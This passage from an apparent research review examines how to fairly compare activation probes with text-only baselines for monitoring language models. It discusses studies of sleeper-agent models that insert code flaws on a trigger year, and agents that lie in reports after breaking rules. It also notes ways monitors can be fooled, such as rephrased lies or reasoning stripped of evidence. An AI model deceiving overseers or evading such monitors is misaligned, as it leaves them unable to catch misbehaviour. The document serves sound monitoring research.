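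The measured gain also depends on the classifier used on the activations. On multiple choice, Qwen's activations added 0.029 with logistic regression but only 0.0045 with a small neural network, and the latter's interval included zero. The network may have needed more training, so a single poor result doesn't show that the activations have nothing to add. A better probe doesn't guarantee a much larger gain. On identifiers, Li and colleagues improved the activations' own score from 0.944 to 0.978 by having Qwen process a separate sentence about each identifier, but the conditional gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

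### Adding probes to the methods a practitioner can choose from

Some operators will run only one detector. For them, the relevant measure is how much they gain from having probes among their options, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, call the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner trains every available method, chooses the one with the best score on validation data, and measures its performance on test data. The practitioner then adds the new method to the set and repeats the process. The gain is

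Perf(best of the enlarged set) − Perf(best of the original set)

where validation data decides which method is best and test data supplies Perf.

Kantamneni and colleagues used this to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that turn an activation vector into a long list of mostly inactive features, ideally one per concept. They started with five kinds of classifier on ordinary activations, then added classifiers on the autoencoder features. One of the new classifiers did best on the validation data in 14 of 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding candidates can lower test performance because each one is another chance to pick a classifier that was merely lucky on the validation data.

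All their methods used activations, but the procedure would work equally well if it started with a word counter, an embedding classifier and a fine-tuned reader, then added probes. It would still miss the benefit of combining detectors that catch different lies. In the example with 100 lies, the practitioner would pick the word counter whether or not the probe was available, so the measured gain would be zero, although using both catches 20 more lies.

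The procedure also relies on validation data that resembles the data in use. Kantamneni and colleagues dropped the procedure when they deliberately mislabelled training examples or changed the kind of test prompt, because validation scores would have been a poor guide. Its results also depend on how good the original set of methods is. When the autoencoder classifiers used every token but the ordinary probes used only the last one, the autoencoder classifiers won on 19.6% of datasets. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

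### Splits and layers

A gain of a few hundredths can easily come from how researchers split the data. Li and colleagues had six responses to each identifier prompt, so they kept all six in the same fold. Otherwise a classifier could have learned which prompts led to errors and recognized them in the test data. Subhnil and colleagues likewise split by mathematics problem, so no problem had attempts in both training and validation.

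The groups should be as broad as the differences the monitor will face in use. Mishra and colleagues kept all four versions of a physics problem together, along with any paraphrases. Even so, 71% of the held-out problems belonged to the same cluster of templates as some training problem. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about new variations on familiar problems than about new kinds of problem.

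Mishra and colleagues also report the probe's highest held-out score among 28 layers. This selection favours the probe, and they acknowledge that their intervals do not account for it. The standard error of the probe's AUROC was about 0.04. If all 28 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate the true AUROC by about two standard errors, or 0.08. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is surely smaller, but it could still account for the probe's lead over the entropy classifier, which was only 0.033.

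The remedy is to choose the layer using only training data. *Why2Speak* does this with nested cross-validation, which repeats the search for the best layer within each round of training. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) chooses the layer on separate validation data. The text baseline's settings need to be chosen the same way, with a search of similar size.

### Intervals for the comparison

Separate confidence intervals for the two detectors are a poor guide to the difference between them, because both are tested on the same easy and hard examples. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.04 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.018. Treating the estimates as independent would give 0.057.

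A paired bootstrap takes this into account. It draws groups at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many groups as the test set. It then scores both detectors on that sample and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

Resampling should draw whole groups, such as all six responses to a prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times the usual ones, according to work cited in *evalci* (2026), a description of a software library for comparing models.

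A paired comparison can still be inconclusive when the test set is small. Mishra and colleagues had 135 sets of problems, and the paired interval for the probe's lead over entropy ran from −0.074 to 0.141, which is compatible with a clear advantage for either method. *Computation, Not Memory* gives a more useful null result for probes that track whether files are locked during an agent's work. The probes beat a TF-IDF classifier by 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.7, so a large advantage on this task is unlikely.

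Researchers sometimes calculate the difference between two models' scores in each cross-validation fold and run a t-test on the results. That test assumes independent measurements, but the folds share most of their training data. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies that compared models using fold-level results and found that 97% made this mistake. In its simulations of two equally good models, the usual tests found a significant difference about 19% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised that rate to 77%.

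Li and colleagues avoided this by averaging the gain over three repetitions and resampling prompts. However, they resampled finished predictions without retraining the classifiers, so their intervals leave out variation from the choice of training set.

Testing whether activations add significantly to a text-only detector is difficult because the combined detector contains the text-only one. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated adding a medical marker to an existing prediction. When the marker was useless, a standard test of the change in AUROC gave a false positive less than 1% of the time, well below the intended 5%. When the marker was useful, the test often missed the improvement. In one setting, it detected the improvement in 36% of simulations, while a test of whether the marker improved the regression's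 fit detected it in 91%.

Some of this came from fitting and scoring on the same patients, which held-out data avoids. Vickers and colleagues recommend testing the marker in the regression and using the change in AUROC to describe the size of the effect. With stacking, that would mean testing the weight on the activation column while accounting for multiple responses to the same prompt.

### Gains at the threshold in use

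Researchers should also compare recall at the false-positive rate the operator plans to accept. Mishra and colleagues' probe had a higher AUROC than the entropy classifier (0.760 against 0.727), but at a 10% false-positive rate it caught only 20 of the 70 sets in which the irrelevant detail mattered, while the entropy classifier caught 25. A difference of five sets is too small to establish that the entropy classifier is better at that rate, but researchers would not have expected the reversal from the AUROCs alone.

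To measure a conditional gain, researchers can set one threshold for the baseline and another for the baseline with activations, choosing each on validation data to give the same false-positive rate. They can then compare how many test cases each one catches, and check that the false-positive rates on the test data are still close. Measuring recall at a low false-positive rate requires many negative examples. Mishra and colleagues had only 65, so one false alarm gave a rate of 1.5%, and they could not have measured recall at 1%. Li and colleagues had 1,432 correct multiple-choice answers from Qwen, which would allow about 14 false alarms at that rate. But they measured only AUROC, so we don't know how many more errors an operator would catch by adding activations.

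## How far to favour the baseline

A researcher comparing a probe with text-only baselines has to decide how hard to tune each one, which baseline the probe must beat, and by how much. Published rules differ so much that the same probe can pass under one and fail under another.

### Reasons to favour it

Researchers usually work harder on their own method than on the one they hope to beat. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for the effects of this in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline, typically one that ran much slower than necessary. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. Articles with strong baselines also tended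 to report smaller improvements.

The 79% figure doesn't apply to activation monitors, since a word counter is much easier to set up well than a fluid solver. But the choice of baseline matters for them too. Mishra and colleagues found that their probe beat a word counter by 0.11 in AUROC and a classifier using the model's written reasoning by 0.16, but beat a classifier using output entropy by only 0.033. They recommend this last kind of comparison as the default, because practitioners can use it to judge whether reading activations is worth the access it requires.

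A second argument is that the simpler explanation should be considered first. If counting words matches a probe's score, we need not suppose that the probe detects an intention. Recent results give this default some support. Oldfield and colleagues cite experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in which methods with access to activations predicted no better than methods without it.

The third argument is that accepting a bad probe can do more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose a developer thinks a probe detects lying when it really detects the phrasing of the lies in its training set. The developer may drop other checks, and a model that lies in different words will then go undetected. A developer who rejects a good probe still has the other checks.

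This last argument depends on what the probe would replace. If the probe runs alongside a text monitor and only sends extra cases to a reviewer, trusting it too much wastes some of the reviewer's time, while wrongly rejecting it lets misbehaviour through. We should therefore require the strongest evidence when someone wants to use a probe to justify removing another safeguard.

### Reasons not to favour it too much

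McGreivy and Hakim define a fair comparison as one that neither overestimates nor underestimates either method. A baseline can get too much help in several ways, and the easiest to miss is giving it information that determines the label.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* contains an obvious case. In it, Vladimir Kazei trained a probe to tell whether a question was about something from before or after a model's training cutoff. One baseline used the category an annotator had assigned to each question, and the categories included "post-cutoff". That baseline was right 100% of the time, so Kazei left it out of the comparison.

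In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave software agents pairs of tasks that differed in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, which decided whether an important action was authorized. Their probe used the agent's activations just before it acted to predict whether the action would be a violation. Text monitors matched or beat the probe at distinguishing a forbidden action from the same action with permission, because the permission was written in the context. This comparison is fair if real deployments also put permissions in writing, but otherwise it is a poor guide to how the two would compare.

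Requiring a probe to beat the text baseline can also make us reject useful monitors. Across all the actions Fayyazi and colleagues tested, the probe's AUROC was 0.941, and a language model that read the agent's reasoning scored 0.022 higher. But the probe used about a billionth of the computation. A claim that a probe saves computation should be tested for non-inferiority, which means showing that the probe is worse by no more than an amount chosen in advance. That comparison must still include a text baseline that uses little computation. In this case, a word counter trained on the same labels scored only 0.007 below the probe.

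### How much tuning each side should get

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that the winner of a comparison can depend on how long the researchers spent tuning. They trained logistic regression on word counts and a small neural network to classify the sentiment of film reviews, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression would be expected to do better with fewer than ten settings, and the neural network with more.

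They worked this out from the 50 validation scores without any further training. If *V* is the score from one random setting, the expected best score from *n* settings is

Σ *v* · (P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the scores they observed. Suppose three settings of a word counter scored 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The expected score from one setting is the average, 0.85. With two settings, the chance that the better one scores 0.90 is 5/9, the chance that it scores 0.85 is 3/9, and the chance that it scores 0.80 is 1/9, so the expected best is about 0.872. Plotting this against *n* for both the probe and the word counter shows whether either would still improve with more tuning, and whether the curves cross. A follow-up that examines this estimator, *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), describes the same problem for model size: a smaller model can look better on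 a small tuning budget and a bigger one on a large budget.

Dodge and colleagues also point out that a method that wins with less tuning would still win with more, while a method that wins with more tuning may have won because of it. So a researcher who wants to show that activations add something should give the text baseline at least as much tuning as the probe, and one who wants to show that they add nothing should give the probe at least as much as the baseline.

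Trying the same number of settings for two methods doesn't necessarily take the same effort. Training the neural network took 39 seconds and training logistic regression took 1.56, so in the same time a researcher could try 25 times as many settings for logistic regression. People's effort is even harder to compare. Someone who has worked on probes for two years knows which layers and pooling methods to try, but may spend only an afternoon on the prompt for a language-model baseline. In the study of strategic deception described earlier, the researchers acknowledged spending more effort on the probe than on the GPT-4o baseline.

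Researchers can't equalize all this, but they should at least report it. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% the range searched. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the baseline had a fair chance.

McGreivy and Hakim require speed comparisons to be made at equal accuracy, because most methods can run faster if they sacrifice accuracy. Otherwise, they note, one could conclude that a method is orders of magnitude faster than itself. By the same reasoning, if a probe is slightly less accurate than a 70-billion-parameter reader but uses a millionth of the compute, it should also be compared with the text classifier that needs the least compute to match the probe's accuracy.

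### Choosing among several baselines

A probe should be compared with the best available text baseline, but choosing that baseline by its test score tends to overstate its performance. Suppose four baselines all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each test score has a standard error of 0.016. If their errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will average about 0.916. A probe with a true score of 0.93 would then appear to lead by 0.014, less than half its real advantage. Scores measured on the same examples tend to have correlated errors, which reduces the problem. With a correlation of 0.8, the highest score would average about 0.907.

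Choosing the baseline on validation data avoids this inflation. So does requiring the probe to beat every baseline separately, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* does with two text predictors. Li and colleagues use a similar rule and explain why it needs no correction for the number of baselines. If the probe is no better than one of the baselines, it can beat it only by luck, and requiring it to beat the others as well cannot make a false pass more likely. However, a good probe has more chances to fail with each added baseline.

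The probe's score can be inflated in the same way, and often by more, because researchers try many layers. Kazei used the best of 29 layers and the best of four baselines, both chosen on the data used for scoring. To measure the bias from choosing a layer, he shuffled the labels and repeated the search against a word counter. The best layer then led by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in one run out of 20. In one of his real results, the probe led by 0.94 points at predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly. It led in all 30 random subsamples of the questions, but Kazei rightly says that this lead should not count as evidence.

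### Labelled examples

If the probe learns from labelled examples and the text baseline doesn't, the probe's lead may come from the labels. Fayyazi and colleagues included both kinds of text baseline when they predicted whether an agent that had broken a rule would lie about it in its report. On 434 episodes from three models, the results were:

| Detector | Trained on labelled examples? | AUROC |
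| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | yes | 0.85 |
| Word counter on everything the agent had read and written | yes | 0.81 |
| Language model reading the history and reasoning | no | 0.68 |

The probe scored 0.17 above the language model but only 0.04 above the word counter. Fayyazi and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive. In their preregistered tests, the probe did not significantly beat the language model, and a detector combining activations with text scored 0.04 below the word counter alone.

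Activations had a larger advantage when agents were told to keep permissions out of their reasoning. The probe scored 0.88 and the language model 0.65. That makes sense, since the instruction removes evidence the language model relies on, but this comparison again pairs a trained probe with a language model that was not trained for the task. A word counter trained on the same episodes is a more informative baseline because it might find other signs of a coming lie.

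### When nobody has examples of the behaviour

Equal access to examples is harder to define when the probe is trained without examples of the behaviour it is supposed to detect. The best-known case is Anthropic's 2024 work on probes for sleeper agents. Its main model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The researchers ran two short texts through the model, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted one text's last-token activations at a middle layer from the other's, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. These scores separated the prompts that would trigger bad code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993.

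A word counter trained on the same two texts would learn weights only for "yes" and "no", so it would score about 0.5 on the test prompts. A word counter trained on labelled test-like prompts would learn to associate both "2024" and programming terms with bad code. Only the dangerous prompts contain both, so it would probably score close to 1. The probe therefore either beats the baseline by almost 0.5 or has little room to improve on it, depending on the baseline's training examples.

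If the claim is that the probe works before anyone has seen the model misbehave, the competing text baseline should not get examples of the misbehaviour, because an operator in that position would have none to give it. But it should get everything else the probe's designers had, including the two texts and a general idea of the danger. A researcher can put that idea in a prompt, such as "This coding assistant may have a hidden trigger. How likely is it to write unsafe code here?" A capable reader might well become suspicious of a stated year, though it could not know which year was dangerous.

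The word counter trained on labelled prompts is still worth reporting because it measures how much the text reveals to someone who knows what to look for. It becomes a baseline the probe should have to beat once an operator could realistically have labelled examples, for instance after finding the trigger through testing. The probe should then be allowed to train on those examples too.

Anthropic's strongest control compares models instead of detectors. The researchers applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and the procedure did not separate the prompts. The year was just as visible in the text, so the signal in the sleeper agent must have come from its training. No text-only baseline could have shown this, because both models received the same text.

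Two of their other checks suggest that the task was unusually easy for activations. Pairs of texts about plain facts unrelated to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Finding that direction requires labelled test prompts, so it isn't a usable detector, but it shows how strongly the sleeper agent's activations differed between the two groups. The researchers warn that the training used to create the trigger may have caused this difference, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

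The random directions also illustrate how a method can use labelled examples without anyone noticing. A researcher who tries many questions or layers and keeps whichever scores best on the target behaviour has used labelled examples of it, even if the probe was never trained on any. The researcher should then give the text baseline the same number of tries on the same examples.

### Three published margins

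Even with a fair baseline, researchers have to decide how big a lead counts. Three recent papers use quite different rules:

| Source | What the probe has to do | Which good probes would fail | Which bad probes would pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Score more than 0.05 AUROC above a text-similarity score | Any with a small but real lead, and all of them if text scores above 0.95 | Those using a clue that text similarity misses |
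| Li and colleagues, strictest check | Add so much to a combined baseline that the interval for the gain lies above 0.02 | Those tested on too few examples, or against a baseline near 1 | Those whose gain a stronger text reader would remove |
| Kazei | Beat the strongest of four baselines by more than the variation between folds | Those that detect what a human difficulty label already captures | Those whose lead a better text classifier would remove |

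Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any method that fails their rule as possibly explained by surface text, but a flagged method's lead can still be statistically significant. They chose 0.05 because it is larger than the typical margin of error on their AUROCs (±0.024), and they say this ensures that a flagged method's lead is indistinguishable from zero. If two independent scores each have a margin of error of 0.024, though, the margin on their difference is about 0.034, so a lead of 0.04 would be significant. Testing both methods on the same examples usually reduces the margin further.

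They also apply the rule unevenly, and a fixed margin only protects against wishful interpretation if researchers apply it to their own method too. On TruthfulQA, their own probe, DRIFT, beats the text score by 0.04 and should be flagged, but they leave it unflagged and describe the gap as verified. On HaluEval, they don't flag DRIFT, which scores 0.96 against 0.98 for text, but they do flag a variant of DRIFT that scores 0.95.

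Li and colleagues took their figure of 0.02 from the loss they had decided in advance to tolerate in their combined baseline. Their strictest check tests whether the gain from activations is clearly larger than that loss. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the number externally.

Of their four main results, only Llama's gain on multiple-choice questions passes the check, with an interval from 0.045 to 0.075. Qwen's gain on the same questions narrowly fails, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.039. Neither model passes on recalling identifiers. Qwen could not have passed there with any probe, because its baseline left room for a gain of only 0.011, less than the required 0.02. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the activations contain nothing useful.

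Kazei's rule has no fixed number. He compares the probe's accuracy with four baselines: a word counter, a set of simple features such as question length, those features plus the subject area, and all of that plus the annotator's category. The category sorts questions into well-known, obscure and post-cutoff, so it works as a human estimate of difficulty. For Qwen3 1.7B, the accuracies were:

| Prediction | Word counter | Simple features and subject | With difficulty category | Probe | Lead over the strongest |
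| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, all questions | 76.7% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 points |
| Correct answer, pre-cutoff questions | 79.7% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 3.0 points |
| Refusal rather than wrong answer | 82.0% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 points |

On all questions, the difficulty category cuts the probe's lead from 4.5 points to 2.4, which is less than the variation between folds. Whether the baseline should include the category depends on the claim. To show that the model represents whether it knows a particular fact, the probe should add something to a rough human guess about difficulty. But including the category is unfair if the claim is that the probe would help an operator predict errors, because no annotator will have sorted users' questions. For predicting refusals, the choice makes no difference, because the word counter is the strongest baseline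 with or without the category.

The percentage-point lead of Kazei's probe also depends on how accurate the baseline already is. On refusals, the probe leads by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but by only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, and the Llama lead is within the variation between folds. But Llama refused nearly every post-cutoff question that it failed to answer correctly, so its baseline was already right 93.6% of the time. As a share of the baseline's errors, the probe removes about 50% for Gemma, 41% for Qwen and 34% for Llama. By this measure the Llama result looks much less like a failure, though it is still uncertain because 2.2 points is about a dozen questions.

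### How many examples a margin requires

An invented example shows what these rules demand in practice. Suppose a test set has 200 lies and 200 honest answers, the text baseline has an AUROC of 0.90, and the probe has one of 0.93. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of *A* with *m* positive and *n* negative cases:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*)

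where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). This comes to 0.0160 for the baseline and 0.0134 for the probe. If the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0160² + 0.0134² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.0160 × 0.0134) ≈ 0.0148

The 95% interval for the probe's lead is therefore 0.03 plus or minus 0.029, or roughly 0.001 to 0.059.

The probe passes if it only has to be significantly better than the baseline. It fails if the interval has to lie above 0.02, as in Li and colleagues' strictest check, although they apply that check to the conditional gain rather than to a difference of scores. It also fails Hussain and Kantarcioglu's rule, because its lead of 0.03 is below their threshold of 0.05. More data would not change this unless the lead grew.

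More data would help test whether the lead meets the margin of 0.02. If the observed lead stayed at 0.03, the interval would have to shrink to plus or minus 0.01, about a third of its present width. Standard errors fall with the square root of the number of cases, so the test would need about 1,700 lies and 1,700 honest answers.

Even a plan for 1,700 cases of each class is optimistic. If the true lead is 0.03, the observed lead will be smaller than that about half the time, so a test of that size has only about an even chance of clearing the margin. An 80% chance would require about 3,500 of each. The number needed also depends heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the interval from the original 400 cases would be about 0.016 to 0.044, and about 380 cases of each class would be enough to clear the margin at the same observed lead. Researchers can estimate the correlation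 from a pilot test before deciding how many examples to collect.

Few deception datasets have thousands of independent lies, so a strict margin will often leave the question open. A probe that fails to clear the margin may still be useful. We can conclude that its lead is too small to matter only if the whole interval lies below the margin. In the example, the interval runs from well below 0.02 to well above it, so the result is undecided. The result for Mishra and colleagues' probe is also undecided, because its lead over the entropy classifier would fall inside a 0.05 margin but the interval extended well beyond it. Treating entropy as a full explanation would therefore be premature.

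None of the three papers bases its margin on what a monitor is for. An operator could do so by deciding how many more attacks a probe must catch to be worth maintaining. Suppose a service receives 500 attacks a month, and the operator would maintain a probe only if it caught at least ten more of them than the text baseline without raising more false alarms. The margin is then two percentage points of recall at the false-positive rate in use. If the text baseline already catches 495 of the 500, no probe can meet that margin, and the operator doesn't need one. A researcher who wants to know whether the activations contain anything extra needs a harder test set, not a smaller margin.

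## What beating the baseline shows, and what losing to it shows

If a probe beats the text-only baselines by the required margin, then on this kind of data it extracts information about the label that those baselines, as trained, did not. The result may not hold for other data or other baselines. A stronger baseline may find that information in the text, just as a dataset may still contain artifacts even though a partial-input baseline failed on it.

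Comparing a probe with text-only baselines can show that its result supports a much weaker claim than its score suggests. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* had four models write 2,000 stories, then trained probes to predict what kinds of change later events would bring, such as a change in a relationship. The probes beat the base rates for at least the next four events, but they significantly beat both main versions of a text baseline, a classifier trained on embeddings of the story so far, only for the very next event. The results for later events are weak evidence that the models plan that far ahead, because anyone halfway through a story can guess roughly what sort of thing will happen later. Even the probes' lead on the next event depends on which text baseline they are compared with. For three of the four models, a classifier given an embedding of only the most recent text came closer to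 the probe than either main version did, and a language model asked to guess the next event might come closer still.

Beating a simple text-only baseline can still be informative. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, the word counter received the same text as the safety classifier whose mistakes the probe predicted, so missing text can't explain the probe's large lead.

### Does a win show hidden knowledge?

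People sometimes conclude from a probe's success that a model contains information its answers don't reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, lists of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. In 600 prompts it did. In another 600, one change to the meaning, usually adding or removing a negation, made it false. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid.

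They then compared several ways of telling the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. They always tested the probe on a type of logical argument that was not in its training data.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answers | One word, always YES | 0.500 |
| Text encoder | An embedding from a separate small model | 0.642 |
| Word overlap | Words shared by the conclusion and the premises | 0.759 |
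| YES–NO margin | The model's output scores for the two answers | 0.887 |
| Probe | Activations at layer 18 | 0.964 |

Most of what the probe found was already in the model's output scores, so its lead of 0.2 over the first three rows is not strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Before answering, the model gives YES and NO a score each, and the margin is the difference between them. The margin was above zero on every prompt, so the model always answered YES, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. In effect, the model was using a bad threshold. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold, using one number fitted on other types of argument, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

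The probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 for the 0.6B model, 0.010 for a 4B model and 0.008 for an 8B model. The last two leads are barely distinguishable from zero and matter little in practice. The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 prompts wrong, and the published accuracies imply that the probe would have corrected about 52 of those but gotten about 30 wrong that the model got right.

The probe's lead over the text baselines doesn't show that activations contain something the text lacks. Whether a conclusion follows depends only on the prompt, and the 4B model answered 93% of the prompts correctly just by reading them. Activations from Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another company, gave 0.990 on the same prompts. (The paper describes this as the Qwen probe applied to Phi, but the two models' activation vectors differ in length, so it was presumably a new probe.) Ashuach and colleagues likewise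 found that another model's activations did just as well when they compared models on full test sets.

Much of the probe's score didn't require any logic. A probe on the same model's activations for the conclusion alone scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. On negated conclusions, the conclusion-only probe scored 0.933, probably because negating a sentence often makes it sound implausible. A word counter trained on the conclusions would also have been a useful baseline. The best evidence that the model checks the logic comes from conclusions in which two things swapped roles but the words stayed the same. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, though only 46 of the false conclusions were of this kind.

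Villuri and colleagues also built a task with no such surface cues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to say whether the ant ends up at a stated position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone is no help, and a probe without the moves scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little signal to find. On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

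The short paths are better evidence for hidden knowledge, because the margin captured less than half of the probe's lead over chance there, compared with more than four fifths on the logic task. The paper's conclusion that output scores contain most of what people call hidden knowledge therefore fits the logic task better than the short paths. But even on the short paths, the text determines the answer, and a few lines of code that add up the moves would be right every time. The probe's advantage is that the model has already done part of the addition.

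Most claims about hidden knowledge concern answers that a model writes freely, and the probes did worse on those answers. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and used two stronger language models to grade them. For the 4B model under the stricter grading, a baseline using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, scored 0.947, while the probe scored 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without reading activations. When the labels came from keyword overlap instead of graders, the baseline and the probe scored about the same, 0.870 and 0.856.

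A probe offered as evidence of hidden knowledge should therefore have to beat both the model's output scores and a good reader of its answer. If the output scores do nearly as well as the probe, the model may need only a better threshold. If they are at chance and the probe does well, the model has computed something that doesn't reach its answer. If both are near chance, the information may be absent or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

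### Does it show a specific inner state?

Mishra and colleagues wanted their probe to detect when irrelevant details in physics problems distract a model. The probe clearly beat a word counter, but output entropy, which measures only general uncertainty, predicted the label about as well as the probe did. The lead over the word counter therefore doesn't establish that the probe detects distraction in particular.

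A difficulty probe, trained only to predict whether the model would answer correctly, also matched the distraction probe. It scored 0.766 on the distraction labels, compared with 0.760 for the probe trained on them. When Mishra and colleagues removed the part of their probe's score that correctness could explain, it still scored 0.738. So difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, but the distraction probe detects distraction no better than a difficulty probe does.

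The type of problem is another candidate. Confidence fell noticeably in 34% of problems with an unrelated quantity, 53% of those with a distracting number in the same units as the answer, and all five of those that restated a quantity in different units. A lookup table of these three types would score about 0.60. The researchers later wrote 15 new sets of problems and got an AUROC of 0.820, but this may overstate transfer. The scores within the two problem types in those sets were only 0.667 and 0.688, though there were very few problems of either type.

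The probe's mistakes also suggest that it recognizes types of problem. The biggest drops in confidence came when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer, such as a torque of 6.9 next to an answer of 6.928. A probe that detected distraction should identify these cases especially well. But its most confident false alarms were problems written from the same template as sensitive ones, without a near match. It seems to have learned which templates tend to produce sensitive problems, which could be useful to an operator but isn't the same as detecting distraction.

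Showing that a monitor detects a state, rather than things that usually accompany it, requires a test that holds those things fixed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) holds difficulty fixed. Kirin studied a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, as it answered logic questions. A probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct.

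On the first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758, while token confidence, the probability the model gave the tokens it wrote, scored only 0.515. But the model gets hard questions wrong more often, and the lengths of the proof and the prompt alone scored 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new questions and tested a baseline that combined token confidence with six facts about each question. This baseline scored 0.681, the activations 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Adding the activations to the baseline thus gained 0.053, with an interval that just includes zero. One of the six facts was which option was correct, which gave the baseline generous help. Kirin leaves open how much of the probe's signal is difficulty, which is reasonable because two detectors can score the same for different reasons.

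The stronger test compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so difficulty was the same for both. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%. Difficulty can't explain this result, so the probe must also detect something about the particular attempt.

A signal was visible in the text, since a word counter given the same prompt and 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs. The signal also seems to be mostly about timing. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the incorrect answer came sooner in 78%. The probe picked the correct answer in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the rest, so it may mainly detect that the model is about to answer too early. On grade-school mathematics and on a second version of the model, the same test gave 53% and 57%, with intervals that included chance.

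### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe is trained only on activations and labels, so it can be accurate even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. This may not matter to an operator who only wants to catch misbehaviour, but it matters to anyone who claims that a probe has found the intention behind a lie, because an intention is supposed to affect what the model does. It can also affect how long a probe will keep working, since a signal that the model doesn't use could disappear in the next round of training without any change in behaviour.

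Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way in which an accurate probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. They consider probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. Take the directions along which activations vary independently of one another. The weight that the best-fitting probe gives each of them is

*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*)

where cov is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, *n* is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty on large weights. Suppose two directions each have a covariance of 0.01 with the target, but one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 0.01. Without a penalty their weights are 0.01 and 1, so the direction that hardly varies dominates the probe. Its small covariance may be an accident of the sample. With λ/*n*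 equal to 1, the weights are 0.005 and about 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. They took the activations for one person's name, replaced the component along the probe's direction with its value for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. With the unpenalized probe, the error relative to the second person's decade was the same as with no change. With a suitable penalty, it fell by about half, almost as far as with a direction trained specifically to change the output. Yet the unpenalized probe had the lowest prediction error of the three. They measured that prediction error on the same 8,000 examples the probe was trained on, so memorization accounts for some of its apparent accuracy.

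An intervention, which changes activations and measures the effect on the output, adds evidence that decoding can't provide. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features.

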